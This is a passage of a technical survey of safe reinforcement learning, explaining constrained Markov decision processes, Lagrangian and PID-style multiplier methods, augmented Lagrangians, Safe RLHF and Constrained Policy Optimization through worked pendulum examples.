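# Safe reinforcement learning with constrained policy updates: methods, tests and replication

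## What a safety constraint is in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a controller tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on what may go wrong while the controller is learning, once it is in use, or both. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a factory robot arm learning to assemble a new product. With complete freedom to explore, the arm could damage itself or the plant, or injure people working nearby. Researchers have defined such limits in several ways that are easy to confuse, and two methods called "safe" can guarantee quite different things.

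### A pendulum and its controller

A pendulum hinged at one end is enough to introduce the vocabulary. Gymnasium's *Pendulum*, a test problem from a widely used open-source library, supplies the numbers. The state of the system is the pendulum's angle and its angular velocity. At every step the controller chooses an action, a torque between −2 and 2 newton metres, and receives the reward

r = −(θ² + 0.1 θ̇² + 0.001 u²)

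where θ is the angle from upright in radians, θ̇ the angular velocity and u the torque. The best possible reward is zero, for a pendulum that stands upright and motionless without any push. The worst is about −16.3. An episode ends after 200 steps.

The policy, written π, is the rule that maps the controller's observations to actions. Here it is a neural network. In most of this literature, the network outputs the mean and spread of a distribution, and the controller draws the torque at random from it. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually discounted by a factor γ per step. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of an immediate one. J_R(π) is the average return of policy π.

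The value V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards, and Q(s,a) is the expected return from s when the first action is a. Their difference, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), is the advantage of that action. Suppose the pendulum leans to the right and the policy's expected return from there is −40. If a hard push to the left would raise it to −30, that push has an advantage of +10.

Suppose a shelf of glassware stands beside the pendulum, so that the tip hits it at any angle beyond one radian. The reward changes smoothly around that angle, with the angle term subtracting 0.81 per step at 0.9 radians and 1.21 at 1.1 radians. A safety constraint sets the limit separately from the reward. The designer defines a cost of 1 for each step beyond one radian and 0 for every other step, then specifies how much cost is acceptable.

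### Policy gradients and actor-critics

A policy-gradient method runs the current policy for some episodes, estimates the advantage of each action taken, and changes the network's weights so that actions with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less so. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the usual estimate of the direction of change:

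ĝ = Ê[ ∇ log π(a|s) · Â(s,a) ]

The gradient ∇ is with respect to the weights, and the hats mark estimates from sampled data. The formula doesn't include the pendulum's equations of motion, so the method needs no model of the system. The same formula also works for costs. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) derives a version for any bounded function of a whole trajectory, including one that records only whether the pendulum ever left its permitted range.

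Returns vary a good deal from episode to episode, which makes these estimates noisy. An actor-critic method reduces the noise with a second network. The actor chooses the actions, while the critic learns the value function and supplies the advantage estimates. This introduces bias, since the critic can be wrong. Constrained versions often train another critic to predict future cost. Mistakes matter more there because, as Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) point out for several methods in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an imperfect cost critic undermines the safety guarantee built on it.

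Four algorithms of this family recur in their constrained forms. The oldest of them rests on the idea of a trust region, a limit on how far one update may move the policy. The usual measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) writes, for an old policy π and a new one π′ in state s, as

D_KL(π‖π′)[s] = E[ log( π(a|s) / π′(a|s) ) ], with a drawn from π

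The divergence is zero when both policies give every action the same probability, and it grows as those probabilities differ more. For two normal torque distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means a distance m apart, it is m²/(2σ²). Shifting the mean torque by 0.1 when the standard deviation is 0.5 therefore gives a divergence of 0.02.

TRPO, the algorithm of *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), picks the policy with the highest estimated advantage among those whose average divergence from the old one is at most δ. This limit is meant to prevent one bad update from causing a neural-network policy's performance to collapse. In theory, the exact update never lowers the return, but TRPO only approximates that update. Achiam and colleagues show that the practical update can lower the return by at most √(2δ)·γ/(1−γ)² times the largest absolute value, across all states, of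 the new policy's average advantage. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that factor is about 1,400, which is so large that TRPO's usual behaviour is a stronger reason to use it than the bound.

PPO, from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), gets a similar effect with less computation. For each sampled action it takes the ratio ρ of the new probability to the old one and maximises the average of

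min( ρ Â, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε) Â )

With ε = 0.2, if a good action had probability 0.10 under the old policy, clipping removes any further gain from raising its probability above 0.12, though an update can still do so.

In DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), the actor outputs a single torque instead of sampling one at random. The critic learns Q(s,a), and DDPG updates the actor's weights in the direction that increases Q. The critic can learn from stored transitions, so DDPG tends to need less new interaction than TRPO or PPO. DDPG explores by adding noise to the torque, and plain noise does not depend on where the glassware is.

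SAC (soft actor-critic) also learns from stored transitions, but its policy is stochastic. It adds an entropy bonus to the reward, which encourages exploration by favoring policies that spread probability over many actions. It trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, because a single critic tends to overestimate the value of actions. Near a safety limit, the entropy bonus can encourage actions that violate it.

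### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard way to attach a limit to these algorithms is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of the states, the actions, the reward function, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A CMDP adds a cost function C and a cost budget d. With R_t and C_t for the reward and cost at step t, the two totals are

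J_R(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ R_t ] and J_C(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ C_t ]

and the problem is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

There may be several costs, each with its own budget. In *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) proposed this as the common formalism for safe exploration. They argued that more reward is always better, but a safety requirement has a natural saturation point, because reducing the cost further below d makes the system no safer in any useful sense.

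The definition above discounts the cost, as Achiam and colleagues do, whereas the experiments of Ray and colleagues add up undiscounted costs over an episode. This makes budgets hard to compare between the two. At γ = 0.99, a breach at step 150 has a weight of 0.22 in the discounted sum and 1 in the undiscounted sum, so a budget of 10 sets a different limit in each.

### An average budget or a limit at every step

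J_C is an average over episodes, and an average can hide almost anything. Take three pendulum policies, undiscounted costs, and a budget of 10 per episode:

| Cost over ten episodes | Average cost | Within a budget of 10? | Episodes with a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 in one episode, 0 in nine | 10 | yes | 1 |
| 10 in every episode | 10 | yes | 10 |
| 0 in every episode | 0 | yes | 0 |

The policy in the top row spends half of one episode in the glassware and still satisfies the constraint. The CMDP constraint does not distinguish it from the policy that grazes the shelf every time. Only the policy in the last row would meet a state-wise constraint, which Zhao and colleagues define as requiring the cost of every transition to stay below a threshold. Their example is a robot that may release a glass only over a stable surface, since a single drop can break the glass however safely the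 robot acted before.

There are intermediate forms. A chance constraint limits the probability of a bad episode, which is 10%, 100% and 0% for the three policies in the table. A constraint on conditional value at risk limits the average cost over the worst fraction of episodes. For the worst tenth, the three policies average 100, 10 and 0. Mestres and colleagues stress that a probability limit and an expected-cost limit are not equivalent, although with a suitable cost, an expected-cost limit can imply a probability limit. In the pendulum example, any episode with a breach costs at least 1, so an average cost of at most 0.1 ensures that at most one episode in ten contains a breach. The policy in the top row also meets that probability limit, but its average cost is a hundred times higher than 0.1.

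The average budget and the strict one have different best policies. *ProSh* (2025) constructs a small problem in which the best policy under an average budget picks each of two actions half the time, for an expected reward of 0.5 and an expected cost of 0.5. A mechanism that forbids unsafe actions outright would block one of the two and never find this solution. Whether that is a drawback depends on what the cost represents. Mixing the actions is sensible if the cost is battery charge, which *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses as an example of a soft constraint, but not if it is collisions. According to *Safe Score Matching* (2026), most methods that learn by interacting with the system solve the average version, so a claim of "constraint satisfaction" without further detail should be read as referring to an average budget.

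### Breaches during learning and breaches afterwards

Learning produces a sequence of policies, and a safety claim may cover all of them or only the last. Zhao and colleagues use this distinction to classify the literature on state-wise constraints. Violations during training are the main concern when a controller learns on real hardware, but they usually harm nobody when it is trained in simulation and then deployed.

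Suppose the pendulum trains for 5,000 episodes, of which the first 1,000 cost 100 each and the rest cost nothing. The finished policy incurs no cost, but the pendulum spent 100,000 steps in the glassware during training. To make this visible, Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the cost rate, which is the total cost in training divided by the number of steps. Here it is 0.1 per step, or 20 per episode, twice the budget of 10. They concede that a much longer run can average away early damage. In this example, 5,000 more episodes without cost would lower the average to 10 per episode, and the run as a whole would meet the budget despite the same 1,000 bad episodes at its start.

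Mestres and colleagues note that the established methods for the average-cost problem generally do not guarantee that the constraint holds throughout learning. This includes constrained policy optimization, which its inventors presented as nearly satisfying the constraint at each iteration.

### How strong the guarantee is

*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) grades safety claims on three levels. At the highest level, the constraint always holds at every time step. At the middle level, it holds with at least a stated probability. At the lowest level, the method only encourages it, for instance with a penalty. The paper places the CMDP's expected-cost budget on the lowest level, even though theorems accompany it. This is fair when considering a single episode, because a limit on expected cost guarantees little about the cost of any one episode.

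A guarantee that holds "with high probability" depends on what is treated as random. For Brunke and colleagues, it is the disturbances that act on the running system. In the main safety theorem of Mestres and colleagues, it is the sampling of the episodes from which the algorithm computes its updates. If each update fails with probability at most 0.001, the guarantee over 500 updates holds with probability at least 0.5, which is not much. Lowering the failure rate to 0.00001 raises that to 0.995 and takes relatively few extra episodes, because the number required grows only with the logarithm of the inverse failure rate. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that the constraint is satisfied to within a margin, which depends on the bias of the estimates and the number of episodes per update. Mestres and colleagues also acknowledge that their implementation on real robots does not meet all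 of the theorem's assumptions.

Safety can be certain only relative to a model. A proof that the pendulum can never pass one radian relies on a nominal model (the approximate equations available before learning) and a bound on that model's error. If the real pendulum is heavier than the bound allows, the proof doesn't apply to it.

This grading is independent of the choice between average and state-wise constraints. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) sets a limit for every step but aims to satisfy it in expectation, so a method with "state-wise" in its name does not necessarily give a hard guarantee.

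### Why a fixed penalty is hard to set

This machinery is needed because it is hard to choose a penalty weight λ that would let us train as usual on the reward R − λC. The weight sets how much reward the controller loses for each step in breach. The right value depends on how much reward the controller can gain from a breach, which nobody knows before training. For example, if swinging through the forbidden zone for 5 steps saves 30 units of reward, the controller still scores higher by doing so whenever λ is below 6.

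Achiam and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a region narrower than the circle. The robot earned reward but incurred very high costs with λ = 1, and avoided the costs but never learned to earn reward with λ = 5, so any usable value lay between the two. Ray and colleagues add that there is no way to check beforehand which λ will give a desired level of safety, and that even a λ that eventually produces a safe policy does not constrain the earlier policies in training.

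### Where a constraint can enter

A reinforcement learning system can apply a safety limit in any of four places, or in more than one. For example, *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends combining soft penalties during training with a hard filter at execution.

The method most similar to a fixed penalty also keeps the constraint in the objective, but it replaces the fixed weight λ with a Lagrange multiplier, which rises when the measured cost exceeds the budget d and falls otherwise. Other methods apply the constraint at the update step, choosing the next policy only from those in the trust region whose predicted cost is at most d.

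The constraint can also apply to each action. With a safety filter, often built from a control barrier function, the network can output any torque, and the filter changes it only if it would move the pendulum towards the shelf too fast. Mestres and colleagues observe that such a filter can make the running system safe without solving the problem of finding the best policy under the constraint. Finally, the constraint can apply to a certificate function, such as a Lyapunov function, which assigns a non-negative number to every state. The policy then has to keep that number falling, or below a bound. This local condition guarantees something about the whole trajectory, either that the pendulum settles upright or that its total cost stays within the budget.

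## Penalising violations with a learned weight

The most common way to add a cost budget to policy-gradient learning is to keep the penalised reward R − λC and adjust λ during training as a Lagrange multiplier, so nobody has to guess its value beforehand.

### From a budget to a penalty

The Lagrangian of the constrained problem is

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

and the constrained problem is equivalent to

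max over π of min over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ).

For a fixed policy, the inner minimisation finds the λ that makes L smallest. If the policy exceeds its budget by 15, L falls by 15 for every unit of λ, without limit, so the minimum is minus infinity. If the policy is within budget, a positive λ raises L or leaves it unchanged, so the minimum is J_R, reached at λ = 0. The outer maximisation therefore selects the policy with the highest return among those within budget.

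In practice, algorithms alternate small steps. They change the policy's weights to raise L, then change λ to lower it. The derivative of L with respect to λ is −(J_C − d), so a downhill step of size α is

λ ← max(0, λ + α (J_C(π) − d)).

The estimate of J_C is usually just the average cost of the latest batch of episodes.

The policy step needs only one change to the ordinary method. While λ is fixed, the term λd is a constant and J_R − λJ_C is the return for the reward R − λC. Advantages are linear in the reward, so the advantage under this penalised reward is A_R − λA_C, and the estimated gradient becomes

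ĝ = Ê[ ∇ log π(a|s) · (Â_R(s,a) − λ Â_C(s,a)) ].

Suppose a hard push on the pendulum has a reward advantage of +10 but also a cost advantage of +4, because it tends to send the tip into the glassware. The combined advantage is 10 − 4λ, which changes sign at λ = 2.5. At λ = 1 it is +6, so the push becomes more probable, and at λ = 3 it is −2, so the push becomes less probable.

PPO-Lagrangian puts this combined advantage into PPO's clipped objective, and TRPO-Lagrangian maximises it within TRPO's trust region. Apart from the cost critic, both algorithms stay the same. Many implementations also divide the combined advantage by 1 + λ, so that λ = 9 puts a weight of 0.1 on reward and 0.9 on cost. For a fixed λ this doesn't change which policy is best, but it stops a large λ from producing huge policy updates.

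### Why the cost swings around the budget

In this example, the cost budget is 25, the multiplier λ starts at 0, and its step size is 0.02. If five successive batches have average episode costs of 40, 40, 30, 20 and 10, the updates set λ to 0.3, 0.6, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3.

The policy that produced the fifth batch is 15 under budget, yet λ is as high as it was after the first batch, when the policy was 15 over. This is because the update adds up past excesses, so λ returns to zero only after the policy has undershot the budget by as much in total as it overshot it. Until then, training keeps penalising cost, and the policy earns less reward than it could within the budget. Once λ is low again, training barely penalises cost, so costs rise.

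A small model makes the cycle explicit. Let g = J_C − d be the excess, and suppose that the cost falls at a rate proportional to how far λ is above some balancing value λ*:

dg/dt = −k (λ − λ*) and dλ/dt = α g.

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives d²g/dt² = −kα g, the equation of a frictionless spring, which oscillates forever. Real policies do not respond this neatly, but the model reproduces the method's flaw, which is that nothing damps the oscillation.

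These swings cause violations during training, even when the average cost ends up near the budget. *Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations* (2021) compared its own method with PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian on a task where a robot must reach a goal among hazards. The robot entered hazards while learning with the Lagrangian methods, but never with the paper's own method. However, that method planned on a 50 × 50 grid of the arena, and few robots have such a grid.

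### Separating the speeds of learning

Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO), which Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor introduced in 2018, handles the feedback between the policy and the multiplier λ by updating them at very different speeds. The critic, which estimates the value of the penalised reward, learns fastest, followed by the policy and then λ.

The proof uses step sizes that shrink over time, for example k^(−0.6) for the critic, k^(−0.8) for the policy and k^(−1) for the multiplier λ at update k. Each of these series has an infinite sum, so the shrinking steps don't stop any component before it converges. The squared step sizes have finite sums, so the noise in the estimates averages out. The ratio of a slower step size to a faster one tends to zero, so the policy barely changes while the critic converges, and λ barely changes while the policy converges. In the limit, each λ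 update uses the cost of a policy that has already adapted to the current λ. This removes the cause of the oscillation in the spring model, where the policy was still adapting when λ changed.

The theorem shows that training converges to a policy that satisfies the constraint if every local minimum of the cost satisfies it. Nobody can check this assumption for a neural network in advance. The policy may also be only locally optimal.

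A slow multiplier also prolongs the violations. If the pendulum starts avoiding the shelf only when λ reaches 0.7, and incurs a cost of 40 per episode until then, a step size of 0.02 gets there in 3 updates and a step size of 0.002 takes 24. The policy is over budget during all the extra updates, which is a poor trade-off on real hardware.

### What a zero duality gap promises

Exchanging the maximum and the minimum gives the dual problem, which is to find the best policy for each λ and then choose the λ whose best policy has the lowest value of L. A slow multiplier solves this problem. The dual value is never lower than the value of the original problem, and the difference is called the duality gap. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) that the gap is zero for CMDPs if some policy stays strictly within the budget.

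This holds even though J_R is not a concave function of the policy. A policy can be described by its occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which it visits each state and takes each action there. Return and cost are linear in these frequencies, and the possible frequencies form a convex set. The constrained problem is therefore a linear programme, as Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) set out in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*.

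By the same theory, the optimal multiplier λ is at most 1/(ζ(1−γ)) for rewards between 0 and 1, where ζ is the amount by which the safest policy undershoots the budget. With γ = 0.99, a ζ of 5 gives a limit of 20, and a ζ of 0.1 gives 1,000. If no policy can meet the budget, λ grows without bound.

The result is weaker for neural policies. A network of fixed size can produce only some of the possible occupancy measures, and these may not form a convex set. Paternain and colleagues still showed that the gap is small if the network can closely approximate every policy. But their result concerns the best policy the network can represent, which gradient steps may never find.

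Even when the duality gap is zero, the policy trained with the best λ may exceed the budget. Consider a single decision between a risky action, with reward 1 and cost 1, and an idle action, with reward 0 and cost 0, under a budget of 0.5. As in the *ProSh* example, the best policy within the budget takes each action half the time and earns 0.5. If p is the probability of the risky action, the Lagrangian is p(1 − λ) + 0.5λ. The dual value is also 0.5, at λ = 1, so there is no gap. But at λ = 1 every p gives the same Lagrangian, so training doesn't favour p = 0.5. If λ is slightly below 1, the best response is always to take the risky action, at twice the budget, and if λ is slightly above 1, it is always to stay idle.

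The plain multiplier does control the average cost over training. Starting from λ = 0, the update rule implies that the average excess over T updates is at most λ_T/(αT), where λ_T is the final multiplier. In the five-batch example this bound is 0.3/(0.02 × 5) = 3, and the average cost was indeed 28, which is 3 above the limit. After 1,000 updates with λ still at 0.3, the average excess would be at most 0.015, even if the costs of individual policies kept swinging between 10 and 40.

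For this reason, the usual guarantees for alternating updates apply to a mixture of all the policies from training. To deploy the mixture, the user stores every policy and draws one at random. Lu and colleagues object that this takes a lot of memory and that the policy drawn may violate the constraint badly. Practitioners instead deploy the last policy, to which the guarantees don't apply.

### Treating the multiplier as a controller

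Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, approached the oscillation as control engineers would. The ordinary update is integral control, since it responds only to the accumulated error. Industrial controllers usually combine it with a proportional term, which responds to the present error, and a derivative term, which responds to the error's rate of change. With g_t for the excess in batch t, a PID multiplier is

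λ_t = max(0, K_P g_t + K_I Σ g + K_D (g_t − g_{t−1})).

The table applies this rule to the same five batches, with K_I = 0.02, K_P = 0.02 and K_D = 0.01.

| Batch cost | Integral only | With proportional term | With proportional and derivative terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 40 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 30 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The table holds the costs fixed, but in training the higher early penalties would have changed them. Still, the proportional term doubles the first response and removes the penalty entirely by the fifth batch. In the spring model, the proportional term adds friction, −kβ dg/dt, where β is the strength of the proportional response, so the oscillation dies out. The derivative term lowers λ while the cost is falling and raises it when the cost starts to climb, possibly before the policy exceeds the cost budget.

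Stooke and colleagues reported state-of-the-art results with PID control on Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks with hazards. Later comparisons are less favourable. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID control and TRPO-Lagrangian, even after considerable tuning. On a simulated car task, the average safety cost was lower with PID control (13.7, compared with 16.7 without it), but the 99th percentile across episodes was higher (83, compared with 64).

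*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) compared a PID version of PPO-Lagrangian with the ordinary version. The PID version got more reward on one task and less on another. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with a speed limit, its reward was 1,579, against 607 for the ordinary version. On PointGoal, where a simple robot drives to goals around hazards, its reward was 6.4, against 21.8. Average costs were close to or below the budget of 25 in all four cases. The PID version seems to have stayed safe on PointGoal largely by making little progress towards the goals.

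In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues trained policies at a range of fixed values of the multiplier λ, plotted return and cost against λ for each task, and compared these profiles with the results of automatic updates. Performance was very sensitive to λ, and no rule of thumb for choosing it worked across tasks. Automatic updates could match the best fixed value and sometimes beat it, possibly because a changing λ leads the policy through different stages of learning. PID control reduced the oscillations but needed careful tuning to do consistently better, which fits the mixed results above.

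In January 2026, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, tried to remove that tuning. Active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) gathers everything unknown about a system into one disturbance, estimates it while the system runs, and cancels it. Here the system is the training process. Its output is the episode cost, its input is λ, and the disturbance includes noise and the effects of the changing policy. (The paper's equations add λ to the acceleration of the cost, but its final update rule follows only if λ is subtracted, as one would expect of a penalty.)

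The method also replaces the fixed budget with a target that tightens gradually. Starting at a steady cost of 40 with a budget of 25, the target after t units of time is

25 + 15 (1 + ct) e^(−ct).

With c = 0.1, the moving target is still 36 at t = 10 and about 25.6 at t = 50. The multiplier responds to the gap between the cost and this target, so a policy that starts far over budget doesn't build up a large penalty in its first few updates. PID control is a special case of the resulting rule.

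The experiments combined the plain, PID and ADRC multipliers with four algorithms on simulated driving and navigation tasks. With PPO on a racing-car task, the share of training spent in violation was 81% for the plain multiplier, 72% for PID and 47% for ADRC. With TRPO on a task where a car pushes a box, the shares were 55%, 45% and 29%. With DDPG on the racing-car task, they hardly differed, at 71%, 72% and 68%. Across the two tasks and four algorithms, ADRC still left between 29% and 71% of training in violation.

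The claim that ADRC removes the need for tuning is harder to accept. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues derive a lower limit for the speed of the disturbance estimate, but the controller has other gains that must also be set. When they varied one of these for PPO on the racing-car task, the violation rate was 70% at a gain of 1, 33% at 0.1 and 20% at 0.01. All three rates were below the PID baseline's 79% in that test, but the choice of gain mattered far more than the choice between a plain multiplier and PID. Results also varied widely between runs. TRPO with a plain multiplier violated the constraint in 64% of training in the main comparison, with a standard deviation of 23 points, and in 87% in the sensitivity test on the same task.

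### Penalising the present excess

Augmented Lagrangian methods come from classical optimisation and lead to a similar correction. They add a quadratic penalty to the objective, so that for a given λ the policy maximises

J_R(π) − (β/2) · max(0, J_C(π) − d + λ/β)².

Differentiating this gives the cost an effective weight of max(0, λ + β(J_C − d)). The weight therefore changes as soon as the policy's cost does, before λ is updated, much as it does with a proportional term.

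The quadratic term also removes the tie in the problem with one risky and one idle action. At λ = 1, the ordinary Lagrangian has the same value for every p, but the augmented objective has a single maximum at the correct policy, p = 0.5. A very small β makes the augmented objective nearly the same as the ordinary Lagrangian, and a very large β makes the optimisation numerically difficult.

Lu and colleagues used this in May 2026 to prove that the last policy converges, without a mixture of policies. Their algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy for the current λ, updates λ and repeats. It needs on the order of 1/ε² multiplier updates and 1/ε⁶ gradient evaluations to bring both the loss of return and the constraint violation below ε, so halving ε can multiply the number of gradient evaluations by 64. The proof covers policies that store a separate probability for every state and action, and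 log-linear policies, whose action preferences are weighted sums of fixed features. It also assumes that every state has some chance of being the starting state.

There is no such theorem for neural networks, so the paper tests them on three simulated robots with speed limits, using five seeds and 10 million steps per run. PPO with the augmented Lagrangian had slightly lower returns than PPO-Lagrangian on all three, with 2,934 against 3,010 on HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner), 3,043 against 3,224 on a four-legged robot, and 1,644 against 1,675 on Hopper. PPO-Lagrangian's average cost was within budget on every robot, while the augmented version slightly exceeded it on the four-legged one. A newer policy-gradient method did better than PPO with the augmented Lagrangian on two of the robots, but its returns were also close to PPO-Lagrangian's. These results suggest that the augmented Lagrangian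 performs about as well as PPO-Lagrangian, although its theory is better.

Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization (CSPO), which Belouadah and colleagues presented in June 2026, adjusts the size of the immediate correction as well. The same change in a network's weights can alter the cost a great deal in one place and hardly at all in another. If ∇g is the gradient of the excess with respect to the weights, the smallest change that removes an excess g, to a first approximation, has length g/‖∇g‖. CSPO therefore uses the effective weight

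λ + κ · max(0, g) / ‖∇g‖²

where κ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the excess that the correction aims to remove. For g = 15 and κ = 0.3, the extra penalty is 0.18 where the gradient has length 5, and 2 where it has length 1.5. This pushes harder where the cost responds weakly and avoids overshooting where it responds strongly. Once the policy is within budget, the correction disappears and leaves the solutions of the original problem unchanged.

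The tests covered nine tasks with a budget of 25 and five seeds. CSPO's average cost was within budget on all nine, while PPO-Lagrangian's was over budget on four, in three cases by less than 2. CSPO earned more than PPO-Lagrangian on eight tasks, most strikingly on Hopper, with 1,692 against 607. On HalfCheetah, however, CSPO earned 2,008, while the PID version of PPO-Lagrangian earned 2,798 within the same budget. Belouadah and colleagues used κ = 0.85 for the walking and running robots and 0.3 for navigation, so knowledge of the tasks gave the method some help. They propose a rule that sets κ automatically from the size of the violation.

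The two 2026 papers tested PPO-Lagrangian on the same robots with the same budget, but its scores differ more between the papers than most methods' scores differ from each other. On Hopper it scored 607 in the CSPO experiments and 1,675 in Lu and colleagues' experiments. On HalfCheetah it scored 1,841 and 3,010, the second well above CSPO's own score. Lu and colleagues searched over several settings for PPO-Lagrangian, including the multiplier's step size, and removed the division by 1 + λ. The papers also summarise their runs differently, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Even so, much of CSPO's apparent advantage on these two robots could come from a poorly tuned baseline.

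### A multiplier for every state

A single λ gives cost the same weight in every state. If the designer wants a limit at every state, the pendulum may need a large weight near the shelf and zero weight when it stands upright. In theory, this requires a separate multiplier for each of infinitely many states. The feasible actor-critic (FAC) approximates these multipliers with a second network that takes the state as input and outputs λ(s). *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark of safe learning methods, identifies this network as the essential difference between TRPO-FAC and TRPO-Lagrangian.

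The network makes the oscillation worse. An update that raises λ beside an obstacle also raises it in nearby safe states, because neural networks generalise. When the policy stops visiting a hazard, later updates can erase the penalty there although the hazard remains. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, added a quadratic penalty and changed how the network learns. For each state they compute the value that the multiplier should have after the update,

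max(0, λ(s) + ρ F(s))

where F(s) is the expected future cost from s and ρ is the strength of the quadratic penalty. They then fit the network to these targets by ordinary regression. A gradient step on the network's weights, which earlier methods used, does not change λ(s) by the intended amount in each state. The multiplier network learns ten times more slowly than the policy and only once every 200 policy updates, a practical version of RCPO's separation of speeds.

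In May 2026 they tested the method with SAC on eight navigation and locomotion tasks, with five seeds and 4 million steps. Its learning curves swung less than those of an ordinary multiplier network, and it had the best overall balance of return and cost among the methods they tried. A version with the quadratic penalty but without the regression oscillated more, so the penalty alone doesn't explain the improvement. The learned multipliers also make physical sense, because the region of high λ around an obstacle grows with the robot's speed, as its braking distance does.

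The experiments used a limit of 0.1 on expected future cost, instead of zero, to keep the policies from becoming too cautious. A state would satisfy this limit if the next step had a 10% chance of a breach and later steps had none. The convergence proof assumes that return is concave and cost convex in the policy, and that the networks represent their targets exactly. The occupancy-measure argument avoids the first assumption for a single budget, but Zhang, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that extending it to infinitely many constraints is difficult.

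### The same update in language models

Developers of language models use the multiplier to balance helpfulness against harm. In Safe RLHF (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness. From these judgements they trained a reward model and a cost model, then fine-tuned a language model with PPO to maximise the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. The policy is the language model, an action is the next piece of text, and λ rises when the average cost exceeds the limit. They updated the logarithm of λ, which keeps λ positive. Safe RLHF-V (2025) applies the same scheme to models that also take images as input. Because the limit applies to an average over prompts, a model can meet it and still give a few very harmful answers.

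## Limiting each policy update to safe changes

The penalty from a Lagrange multiplier rises only after a policy has exceeded its cost limit. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, is meant to prevent such violations. At each update, it predicts the cost of the candidate policies inside the trust region and picks the best one whose predicted cost is within the limit.

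### Predicting the cost of an untried policy

The prediction starts from an exact identity. For an old policy π and a new policy π′,

J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = 1/(1−γ) · E[ A_C(s,a) ], with s drawn from d′ and a from π′

where A_C is the old policy's cost advantage and d′ is the discounted frequency with which the new policy visits each state. The factor 1/(1−γ) turns an average per step into a total. The identity cannot be used directly, because nobody knows which states a policy will visit until it has run. CPO therefore keeps the new policy's actions but uses the old policy's state frequencies d_π, for which it already has data. This gives the surrogate cost:

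J_C(π) + 1/(1−γ) · E[ A_C(s,a) ], with s drawn from d_π and a from π′.

Suppose the pendulum spends 5% of its time leaning to the right. In those states, the new policy moves two percentage points of probability from an action with a cost advantage of 0 to a hard push with a cost advantage of +4. With γ = 0.99, the predicted increase in cost is 0.05 × 0.02 × 4 / 0.01 = 0.4. This surrogate prediction doesn't account for the new policy possibly making the pendulum lean right more than 5% of the time.

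Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on this error. Two policies that act almost alike visit almost the same states. The difference between their state frequencies, summed over all states, is at most 2γ/(1−γ) times the average total variation distance D_TV between their actions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in action probabilities. Let ε_C be the largest absolute value, across all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. The surrogate is then wrong by at most

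2γ ε_C / (1−γ)² · E[ D_TV(π′‖π)[s] ].

The same bound holds for rewards. Earlier bounds of this kind used the largest divergence in any state, which can't be determined from sampled episodes. This one uses an average that can be estimated from them. Pinsker's inequality, D_TV ≤ √(D_KL/2), links the bound to the KL divergence that a trust region limits.

### From the bound to an update

An update can guarantee safety by adding the largest error the bound allows to the surrogate cost and keeping the sum within the budget. If the initial policy is within budget, every later policy will be too. A similar correction to the reward ensures that the return never falls.

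The steps would be tiny, however. With γ = 0.99 and ε_C = 1, the correction is about 14,000 times the square root of the KL divergence. A policy that is 10 under budget could then move by a divergence of at most 5 × 10⁻⁷, even if the move left the surrogate cost unchanged. A typical trust region of 0.01 is about 20,000 times larger. Achiam and colleagues therefore dropped the correction and used a trust region:

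maximise E[ A_R(s,a) ] subject to surrogate cost ≤ d and average KL divergence ≤ δ.

Even this problem is too expensive to solve exactly for a neural network. For small steps, CPO treats reward and cost as linear in the weights and the divergence as quadratic. If x is the change in the weights, g the gradient of the reward objective, b the gradient of the surrogate cost and c = J_C(π) − d the present excess, the problem becomes

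maximise gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ.

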